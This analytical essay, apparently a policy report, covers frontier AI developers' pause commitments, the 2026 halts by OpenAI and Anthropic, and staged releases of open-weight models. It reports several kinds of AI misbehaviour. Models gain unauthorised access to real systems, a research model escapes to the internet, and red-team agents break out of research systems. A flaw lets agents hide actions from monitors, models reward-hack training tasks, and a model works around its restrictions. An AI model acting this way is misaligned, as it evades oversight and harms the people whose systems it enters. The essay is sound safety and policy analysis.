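Anthropic described the version of its policy in force in May 2025 as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this language. Anthropic's stronger measures, including security that could stop governments from stealing model weights, became recommendations for the whole industry.

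Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear event it could use to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its biology tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but they couldn't prove that it was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also inconclusive.

This is a good reason to distrust precise thresholds, but a weaker reason to give up the pause. A company can act as soon as it cannot rule out that a model is dangerous, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. It would then have more false alarms, some of them expensive.

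Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and increasingly put economic growth and competition first, and that the next safeguards would be difficult to put in place. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. If Anthropic had promised to wait for such protection, it might have had to stop for years.

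Anthropic's main argument, as Williams and Freund report it, was that if it stopped while less careful companies continued, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. Whether that would happen depends on how rivals would respond. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Admitting it is less burdensome under version 3.0, so Anthropic may be more candid, but the admission also changes less.

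Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They were critical at first but came to prefer the third option, because they would rather have honesty about constraints than promises a company won't keep. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

Anthropic could instead have kept the pause but let someone outside the company decide whether an exception applied. Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations exist to carry out broad outside reviews of its safety. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create them, for example by committing to work with them.

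They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Breaking an explicit promise would have drawn attention from the public and perhaps from regulators. A pause would also have convincingly shown that the company took the danger seriously, whereas people would be much less alarmed if Anthropic said in a report that the risk was too high but defended the release. They also fear that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing reports like Anthropic's new ones.

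Others felt misled. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that it was easy to read it as a binding promise to pause. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky answered that new projects often change beyond recognition, and that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what. But it is hard to blame readers for taking the promise at face value, because the 2023 policy put it in bold type and the emergency exception eight pages later, in a list of procedures.

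Anthropic has kept its ASL-3 safeguards, with some additions. If it goes ahead with a model partly because competitors pose similar risks, its board and the trust must approve the report that explains the decision. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, and later that month it gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports.

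### The halts of 2026

Version 3.0 also removed the old policy's references to cyberattacks, which had never been a formal category with a threshold. Within five months, cyber incidents led Anthropic and OpenAI to stop some of their work.

| Company and time | Trigger | What stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Flawed training tasks | Changes to the tasks used in reinforcement learning | After about a month, with a new review process |
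| OpenAI, after the July break-in | The Hugging Face incident | Reinforcement learning for the latest models it planned to release | After two weeks, with better isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Signs that Astra might be Critical in hacking | Work on Astra that did not meet new security rules | In stages, as each kind of work met the rules |
| Anthropic, summer | Models' unauthorised access to real systems | Some hacking tests and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Mostly by 31 August, with new monitoring |
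| OpenAI, September | A research model's escape to the internet | Training of its most capable models | After 11 days, with internet access blocked |
| OpenAI, late September | Alignment tests | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI chose not to release the model |

Only the halt of 7 August clearly followed from a capability threshold. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its unreleased model Astra. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios suggested in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of the model's cyberattack capabilities.

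The two-week pause is harder to classify. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cites both the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy had committed it to pausing development at the Critical level. But OpenAI later said it used the two weeks to secure its training systems after the break-in, so the break-in was probably the main trigger. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

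### How the Astra pause ended

By 1 September OpenAI was sure that Astra had reached Critical. The model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, the test on which Z.AI reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Astra did well again, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In a separate test by experts, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a web page.

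OpenAI had therefore acted more than three weeks before it was certain. This is how a precautionary trigger should work, and it shows that ambiguous results don't have to prevent a pause.

The condition for ending the pause was less satisfactory. OpenAI was still defining the new security rules in August, after the threshold had been reached, and then decided for itself whether it had met them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring that could stop unauthorised actions, and limited the most advanced hacking features to a small group of testers. It judged these safeguards sufficient for release.

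OpenAI estimated that the monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If an automated alert indicates that a model may have broken an important security rule, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the work.

Astra's hacking ability did not fall during the pause. OpenAI ended the pause by building controls around the model, and almost none of them would work on published weights. A developer that wanted to publish a model like Astra would have to reduce the ability itself and show through testing that fine-tuning did not restore it. Until then, it could only offer the model as a hosted service or use it only internally. Z.AI's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights is the closest any open-weight developer came to a threshold-based pause in 2026.

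### Halts after incidents

Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI's capability threshold drew attention to one model while others were already causing harm. A capability threshold is based on whether a model could carry out a serious attack, but in July the agents' behaviour, their internet access and the lack of monitoring mattered just as much.

Anthropic had a similar experience. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems after an outside tester mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Five days later, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during another test. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pre-release checks did not reveal that its models could misbehave this badly.

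According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. It built a program that detects when a model tries to break out of a test, blocks the action and alerts a person. Outside testers had to accept new rules before resuming, including checking that the test computer was sealed and telling the model exactly what it could attack. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had restarted, although some high-risk training tasks still needed manual review.

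Anthropic had not promised to pause when it made these halts, so a company can stop without such a promise. But the halts were partial, lasted only weeks, and were meant to fix faults that could have embarrassed the company again. They are poor evidence that it would stop everything for a year because of a danger that had not yet hurt anyone, which is when a promise matters most.

Anthropic's earlier halt, in April, was the most preventive of the year. The company had noticed that its models were learning to cheat on training tasks by earning rewards without doing the work. It froze all changes to these tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It later deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to a greater degree than the company's released models did.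 This supports Anthropic's belief that the freeze helped, although the July incidents still happened.

OpenAI's improvements in August did not prevent another escape. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and restarted training on 1 October. It said it had found no escape route that agents could easily use without being detected by its monitors.

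Two such escapes in three months suggest that OpenAI ended the earlier pause too soon or used it to fix the wrong things. Testing whether agents could still escape was a better condition for restarting than completing a list of improvements. But OpenAI again judged the result itself, and according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it announced the restart only on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and the safety group Redwood Research had published a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

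### A release stopped by alignment tests

OpenAI had a different reason for not releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Both are matters of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend, and a threshold based only on capability would not have detected the problem.

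Jain described a trade-off in how persistent a model should be. A model that gives up at every obstacle is of little use, and GPT-6.1 Astra persisted better than earlier models. But a model that persists too much may work around a restriction it should have followed. OpenAI could decline the release without losing much, because its customers still had other models to use.

An open-weight developer should run such tests too, because most people who download a model want it to follow their instructions and could be harmed if it goes beyond them. A model that passes would be safer for these users, but passing would do less to protect anyone from criminals, who can train the model to ignore limits. If the model does badly, the developer should delay publication even if the model is below every capability threshold.

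## Releasing a model in stages

A developer that delays publication learns more from the delay if some people can already use the model. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and decides after each step whether to continue. Each stage should produce evidence about how people use and misuse the model while the developer can still cancel the next stage. A staged release also gives other people time to prepare. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford University, OpenAI released GPT-2 slowly to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt to large language models.

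Developers can stage a release by size, publishing a small version of the model before the larger ones. Publishing even the small version is irreversible, and doing so helps with the next decision only if that version is a good guide to what the larger ones will do. Developers can also stage a release by access, starting with a few vetted testers, but they then learn only what those testers think to look for. They can also stage it by time, hosting the model for the public before publishing its weights, which lets them log requests and ban accounts. But customers use the hosted model with its safeguards on, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what people will do once they can retrain it.

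### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could write several coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails and flood social media with abuse. OpenAI therefore published only the smallest of four versions at first, with 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI and its partners learned in those nine months.

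OpenAI also staged access to the larger versions. Four academic partners studied them, either under an agreement that ruled out commercial use or through a secure interface for generating text. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate, so adding testers this way was slow.

Kreps and McCain at Cornell University tested whether readers would believe news stories written by GPT-2. They gave three versions of the model the opening of a New York Times article, generated 20 continuations with each version and kept the three or four most readable. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and stories from the two larger versions credible about 75% of the time, similar to the rate for real New York Times articles.

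Kreps and McCain ran a second study in which a program, rather than a person, filtered the stories, because a propagandist who wants thousands of stories can't read them all. The two largest versions differed less in credibility than the 355-million and 774-million versions did, and mainly in their best stories. Readers often noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story sounded plausible. OpenAI also found no significant difference between the two largest versions in its tests for gender, racial and religious bias. These results helped with the last decision, because they suggested that publishing the largest version would add less than the previous step had.

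OpenAI studied how well software could distinguish GPT-2's text from human text. A simple program was 88% accurate for the smallest version of the model and 74% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector that OpenAI built from another language model, RoBERTa, was about 95% accurate on the largest version.

Even 95% accuracy is less useful than it sounds, because OpenAI tested its detector on equal numbers of human and machine texts. Suppose a website receives 10,000 posts, 100 of them written by a machine, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It flags 95 machine posts and 495 human ones, so about 84% of the flagged posts were written by humans. Attackers can also adapt. In one test, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews without updating the detector, and accuracy fell to 76%. Solaiman and colleagues expected websites to use other signs as well, such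 as how many accounts share an IP address.

OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate groups. It found people discussing how to misuse the model, but they showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI saw no evidence that they were writing the code to do it. These discussions had declined by mid-May.

Partner researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, and the resulting models produced text consistent with each ideology. Fine-tuning also made the text much harder for an existing detector to recognise. GPT-2 could therefore help extremists, but few seemed to be trying to use it.

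Nine months of monitoring gave OpenAI good evidence about amateurs but very little about the attackers it considered most capable. OpenAI thought that the people most likely to have the means and motive to misuse GPT-2 were skilled, well-funded groups, such as those that work for governments. These groups don't plan their operations on public forums, and OpenAI admitted that it could not observe them well, though it knew that several governments had experimented with language models like GPT-2.

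Meanwhile, outsiders were building their own versions. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish his model after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that it was possible. OpenAI had tried, mostly without success, to find out how such projects were progressing. It concluded that it could no longer rely on secrecy because it had already described the model and released smaller versions.

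Many researchers thought OpenAI had been too cautious. They accused it of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and complained that academics could not check its claims without access to the model. OpenAI's monitoring gave these critics some support, because the company believed press coverage of its announcement had prompted much of the talk about misuse.

Another objection came from Zellers and colleagues, who had built GROVER, a model that could write and detect fake news. They argued that publishing such models helps defenders, because a model that writes fake text is also the best tool for detecting it. OpenAI's results partly contradicted this. RoBERTa, which was not designed to generate text, made a better detector than a GPT-2 model of equivalent capacity.

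OpenAI said that finding real cases of misuse would affect when it took the next step, but it didn't say how many cases or how serious they would have to be. A large spam campaign using the 355-million-parameter version would probably have delayed the 774-million one, but outsiders had no way to predict whether a few suspicious posts would have been enough.

### When the weights leak

A stage ends early if someone leaks the weights. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and intended to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the service opened, according to Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

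Meta's release of its language model LLaMA failed in a similar way. In February 2023 Meta invited researchers to apply for the weights and let approved applicants download them under a non-commercial licence. Meta could not control what recipients did with the weights, and about a week later someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous forum, so people who had never applied could download the model.

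In 2019 OpenAI had warned that the risk of a premature release rises with the number of partners. If each of *n* recipients has an independent chance *q* of leaking the weights, through carelessness, theft or intent, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking the model, an invented figure, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4% with four recipients and more than 99% with 500. Tse and colleagues include controlled downloads for approved users among the options for a risky model. LLaMA leaked after a release of this kind, so a developer should offer such downloads only if it could accept the model becoming public. Vetted researchers can do much of the same work, including fine-tuning, on the developer's own servers without holding a copy.

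### OpenAI's delays in 2025

OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until gpt-oss in 2025. Sam Altman postponed that release twice. In June he moved it to later in the summer, saying that OpenAI's researchers had made an unexpected advance and needed more time. In July, about a week before the new launch date, he postponed it again for further safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and gave no new date. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August.

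Only the second delay was for safety. Unlike the stages of GPT-2's release, it did not let the public use the model, so the evidence had to come from tests, including the malicious fine-tuning that outside groups had reviewed. Because OpenAI did not disclose its thresholds, outsiders cannot tell how close it came to stopping the release.

### GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that this ability had grown faster than the company expected. Axios reports that Z.AI had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the surprise was how good it became at turning flaws into working attacks.

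Sources differ on who could use the model during the delay. Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI co-wrote, say that vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI opened the API and widened access, and finally it published the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written before the weights came out, lists the model as available through the API and to subscribers paying $18 a month or more. If ordinary customers were using the model, Z.AI could have observed misuse as well as test results. Neither source describes any misuse that Z.AI found.

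ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the partners included researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and the security companies and laboratories Qi An Xin, Venustech, Tencent Xuanwu Lab, DarkNavy, CyberKunlun and Cloudbreak. With the model's help, they found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, some of them in Android, Windows and macOS.

ChinaTechNews calls this work red-teaming, but the work tested other people's software. It showed that the model was very good at finding flaws, which was already the reason for the delay, but not whether the model would refuse to help a criminal or how much more dangerous fine-tuning could make it. Most of the work also seems to have been done before the delay began, because Axios reported more than 2,400 flaws on launch day.

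Z.AI chose these partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access to a model. Testers the developer picks may worry about losing access if they publish unflattering results. A board would remove that worry, and could also bring in people the developer would not have thought of.

The two weeks were due to end around 28 August. Z.AI published the weights early, on 25 August, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article by the Italian technology firm noze.

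It is hard to establish what changed in the meantime. Z.AI had promised to test and strengthen the model's safety and security controls. Tse and colleagues state that it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations, but they cite Z.AI's announcement of 14 August, which could only have described a plan. Z.AI would know whether it carried out the plan, and its staff helped write the framework. Still, the model card released with the weights gives scores and instructions for running the model but no results from a safety evaluation.

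An outside test suggests that any improvement in the model's refusals was modest. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (September 2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests.

The clearest documented change is in the licence. Z.AI had published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with a model. GLM-5.3's licence repeats most of that text but adds a condition for companies that sell access to the model or let customers fine-tune it on their servers. If such a company and its affiliates have taken in more than $10 billion in any 12 months, it must pass a security review by Z.AI before using the model commercially. Z.AI decides what the review covers. According to noze's article, the condition does not apply to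 companies that build the model into a particular feature of a product, or that only pass requests on to another host.

The condition therefore affects mainly the largest cloud companies. A review could push them to filter requests and monitor accounts, which would protect against criminals who rent access from them but not against those who run the model on their own machines. The motive may also be partly commercial. In *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) place the new licence among several from leading Chinese developers that restrict other companies' use of their models. The Kimi K3 licence, for example, requires hosting firms to sign commercial agreements. Brand and Lambert also point out that the new licence does not define "affiliates", so some companies may not know whether it applies to them.

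Z.AI published the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under the plain MIT licence while it was still holding back the full model. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times. The hacking scores on Z.AI's model card are for the full model, so they don't show how much of its hacking ability Flash shares. If Flash shares most of it, the delay gave very little protection.

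Flash also went through a hosted stage. Brand and Lambert report that Z.AI first offered it free under the name Ox Alpha, without revealing who had made it, and that users' guesses about its origin built excitement before the release. Such public testing can tell a developer a lot about how people use a model, but Z.AI seems to have used it mainly for marketing.

Z.AI did not announce any result that would have made it withhold the weights for longer. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on 17 August that open models with such strong hacking skills would probably make attacks much worse, but the release went ahead. Z.AI acknowledged at launch that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. The delay was an improvement on the GLM-5.2 release, and it gave security companies some time with the model before everyone else. But because Z.AI stated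 no condition for stopping the release, the delay was closer to a postponed launch than to a decision that could have gone either way.

### Thinking Machines' proposal

Two weeks before GLM-5.3's launch, Thinking Machines proposed a staged release with no fixed end date. At each step, the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supported and use what it learned to decide on the next step. A model that is too risky to publish now could become safe enough later, as defences improve.

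Developers would base the decision on which harmful tasks the model can complete, how easy it is to use for them and what happens when someone removes its safeguards. They would also consider the "ecosystem" around the model, including whether organisations can fix flaws quickly and detect attacks in progress. Thinking Machines recognises that defenders learn by working with capable models, but that every group given access may include attackers. To manage this, it suggests monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and the vetting of defenders. It also wants the stages to move fast enough that what defenders learn is still useful.

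Hosted fine-tuning is the most valuable of these suggestions for an open-weight release. It lets people change the model much as they would after publication, while the weights stay on the developer's servers and the developer can see what they train it to do. Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in the idea because it sells a fine-tuning service, Tinker, but the reasoning does not depend on that. The phrase "when the evidence supports it" is the proposal's weak point, because two developers could follow the same path and disagree about whether a result justified the next step.

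Thinking Machines also described how it tested its own open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its internal tests covered knowledge and practical use of dangerous science and hacking, as well as a wide range of harmful requests. They also paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. These pairs helped show whether the models could distinguish dangerous requests from those that only looked suspicious.

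Four outside organisations tested Inkling before publication:

- Scale AI looked for ways to make it break Thinking Machines' rules on general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, including on suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and hacking.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model recognised tests.

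Together with Thinking Machines' own fine-tuning study, these tests were broader than those Z.AI described for GLM-5.3, and using a different specialist for each danger was sensible. Thinking Machines concluded that publishing the models was unlikely to add materially to the risk that other open-weight models already posed. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, could make existing dangers easier to exploit.

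Thinking Machines would therefore have stopped the release if testing had shown a clear increase over existing open models, although it did not say how large an increase. This standard was adequate for Inkling, which was not among the most capable models. Under the company's own path, a frontier model would have to meet a higher standard, because its similarity to rival models would not show that the ecosystem is ready for it.

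### What a short stage can reveal

A week can be enough for a useful outside test. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July. Because of the model's hosting setup, they could run only a selection of tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench's 41 tasks alone. Even so, they found that Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome on that test, running any code the attacker wants on the target, while the strongest American models reached it on an average of 20 tasks.

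*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites this result to suggest that alarm about open models may be exaggerated. But the result offers little reassurance about GLM-5.3, which scored 22 percentage points higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench in Z.AI's tests.

Other tests need more time. Active Site's laboratory trial gave its participants eight weeks, so a developer could not get such evidence about biology in two weeks. Solaiman's 2023 paper found no standard length for a stage and noted that serious research on a model's effects on society takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

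Watching for real misuse is slower still. If serious incidents happen at random at an average rate of *r* a week, and the developer notices a share *d* of them, the chance of noticing at least one in *t* weeks is

1 − e^(−*rdt*).

Suppose there is one serious incident every 13 weeks on average and the developer notices half of them. A two-week stage then has about a 7% chance of revealing one, while a nine-month stage like GPT-2's has about a 78% chance. Two weeks without a noticed incident would therefore be almost no evidence that serious misuse was rare. A two-week stage could still reveal common problems, such as many customers asking for help with scams.

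The calculation also assumes that attackers will behave the same way during the hosted stage as after the weights are released. A criminal who knows that the weights will be public in two weeks has good reason to wait, because the hosted service keeps records and the downloaded model does not. A hosted stage is least likely to catch the most careful attackers, much as OpenAI's forum monitoring missed government groups in 2019. Developers can partly correct for this by keeping the publication date open, but attackers who expect an open-weight release will probably wait anyway.

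A short stage also gives defenders a head start of limited value. Security researchers commonly allow a software maker 90 days to fix a reported flaw, and users then have to install the fix. Two weeks is too short to do both for most of the 2,436 flaws that GLM-5.3's testers found. GLM-5.3's attacks on unpatched copies of Firefox showed that the danger continues after a fix exists.

For an open-weight model, tests are the most likely source of evidence that would justify stopping within a few weeks, so the developer should decide in advance which test result would make it stop. Larch, for example, could host its next model on its own servers and have vetted testers fine-tune it there for hacking. It would announce beforehand that it would withhold the weights if any of the testers' versions broke into the simulated network at least 30 times in 100 attempts. It would also set a minimum length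 for the stage, based on its slowest test, and extend the stage if the testers ran out of time. If customers misused the model in a way that Larch's threat scenarios had left out, Larch would stop and test for that danger too. If customers did not, Larch would treat that as weak evidence of safety and rely on the tests.

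## What one developer's restraint achieves when others release

Suppose Larch's testers break into the simulated network in 45 of 100 attempts, and Larch withholds the weights as it promised. Four months later, a rival publishes a model that succeeds in 46. Criminals now have a model about as capable of such attacks as the one Larch withheld, Larch has lost customers to the rival, and hospitals and researchers have gone four months without a useful model. If most delays end this way, their value is questionable.

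A developer that holds back its model does lose business to those that release theirs. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report on American companies' use of Chinese models. On OpenRouter, which routes requests to different models, 60% of American traffic in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they may care more about price than most, but the figures also leave out everyone who runs a model on their own machines.

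### What a delay is worth

Withholding a model buys nothing if people can already download one that is as capable and as cheap to run. If the model is ahead of the open competition, withholding it buys time until someone else publishes an equal. The value of that time is roughly

*m* × (*h* − *b*) + *p*,

where *m* is the number of months before an equal model appears, *h* is the harm the model would be expected to do each month, *b* is the benefit the public loses each month, and *p* is the later harm that defenders prevent because they used the time well. The objection assumes that *m* is small and *p* is zero.

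The size of *m* depends on how many rivals are willing to publish. Suppose there are four, and each would take an average of 12 months to release an equal model, at random and independently of the others. The first equal model then arrives after an average of 12 ÷ 4 = 3 months. The average wait rises to four months if one of the four also holds back, to six if two do, and to 12 if three do. The first rival to join Larch therefore adds one month, while the third adds six. One company's restraint achieves little when many others publish, but each further company that holds back adds more delay than the last. Real rivals learn from one another and tend to arrive close together, so the first few to join might add even less.

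Larch's own choices also affect how fast its rivals move. Rivals can build on published weights, as Anysphere did when it used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own coding model, according to Uren. They can also use a hosted model through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Withholding the weights while selling unlimited access to the outputs therefore delays rivals less than it seems to.

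Rivals may also copy restraint. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, around the time that Tencent and Moonshot weakened their models' hacking capabilities. But this followed a Chinese government proposal to ban the export of such technology, so it is better evidence of government pressure than of developers copying each other. Carelessness can spread too. When DeepSeek published V3.2 without reporting any safety tests, Transformer warned that this would strengthen the case for American companies to cut corners.

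The formula leaves out another benefit of restraint at the frontier. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Chinese experts expect American companies to run into new dangers first. Beijing would then have time to block a release or require a particular fix. This works much better if the leading company hosts its model, because the company can then shut down whatever goes wrong.

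### Four months in cybersecurity

Defenders had a window of about this length in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, and Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that it added 150 more in 15 countries in June. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August, but that model was weaker than the closed frontier models, so the window for abilities like Mythos's was longer.

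In 120 days, defenders might spend two weeks finding and checking flaws, then give the software makers the usual 90 days to fix them. That leaves 16 days for everyone to install the fixes, which is enough for browsers and phones that update themselves, but not for a hospital scanner or a factory controller that someone must take out of service first. A project run by two volunteers may also struggle to make many urgent repairs at once. GLM-5.3's testers found 2,436 flaws, about nine per project.

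Fixes can put organisations that are slow to install them in more danger. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, and GLM-5.3 has already turned public Firefox fixes into working attacks. If thousands of fixes appear just before a strong open model is released, organisations that have not installed them are easy targets. So it matters who gets help installing them. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and distribute fixes, including to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

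Four months is too short to replace equipment that no longer gets updates, rewrite old software in safer programming languages or train many new security staff. Defenders also get none of these benefits unless someone lets them use the model, or one like it, so they can't use the delay well if a company withholds its model from everyone. Z.AI did better in this respect because, according to Ding and Anderson, it alerted organisations to flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3.

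### Four months in biosecurity

The same four months allow less preparation in biology. Companies that sell DNA could tighten their checks on customers and orders, and governments could add to their stocks of masks and existing drugs. Researchers could run a laboratory study the length of Active Site's eight-week trial, but only if they had already recruited participants and equipped the laboratory.

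Nobody could develop and distribute a vaccine in that time. Regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was extraordinarily fast, and vaccinating most of the world took far longer. Defenders also would not know which pathogen to prepare for. Better ventilation in public buildings and routine monitoring for new diseases would help against many pathogens, but they take years to install.

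Delaying the release of a model that poses biological risks therefore mostly postpones the danger, though even that can be very valuable. Suppose, for illustration, that publishing a model would create a 1% chance per year of an attack that killed a million people. A four-month delay would avoid about a 0.33% chance of an attack, or some 3,300 expected deaths. But unless defences improved in the meantime, the same 1% annual risk would begin when the rival published. A single company's delay is therefore a poor defence against biological attacks, although a collective delay of several years could allow lasting improvements in defences.

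### The argument of July 2026

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July brought these questions into American politics. Some officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and on 24 July a group of companies published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), which opposed restricting open weights. The letter had 77 signatories when Amodei replied three days later, according to PPC Land, and more than 270 by 3 August. Google and OpenAI signed later than the first group, which left Anthropic as the only frontier developer that had declined to sign, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

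The signatories argue that closed models are not safe by default, because thieves can steal them and they can fail in ways outsiders cannot see. If a few companies control all the advanced models, a failure at one affects everyone who depends on it. Open weights let many more people look for faults and build safeguards. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of the weights on release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They support testing and red-teaming, but want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

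This last demand is hard to reconcile with what they concede. Nobody can recall published weights once they have done demonstrable harm, so test results would have to count as evidence too.

In his reply, published by Anthropic, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thinks stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would be pointless, since the people who worry him are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

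Amodei disagrees with the letter mainly about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He gives biology as a counterexample, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while the defence would take years. He wants tests to settle such questions, but a test of a model can only measure what it helps people do, not whether society could respond in time.

The two sides are closer than the headlines suggested. OpenAI signed the letter although it had called in June for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release. The sides still disagree about whether a bad test result should be enough to stop publication. The letter contains no such rule, but Amodei's mandatory tests would have little point without one.

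People outside the large AI companies did not fully agree with either side. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026), an independent software developer, thought it reasonable for the signatories to fear restrictions in the name of safety, because the government had recently intervened against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found Anthropic's worries about hacking credible, but argued that restricting access would not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers. It recommended regulating models by capability and risk instead of by openness alone. Kapoor and colleagues' work on marginal risk supports a similar approach.

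### Do thresholds protect incumbents?

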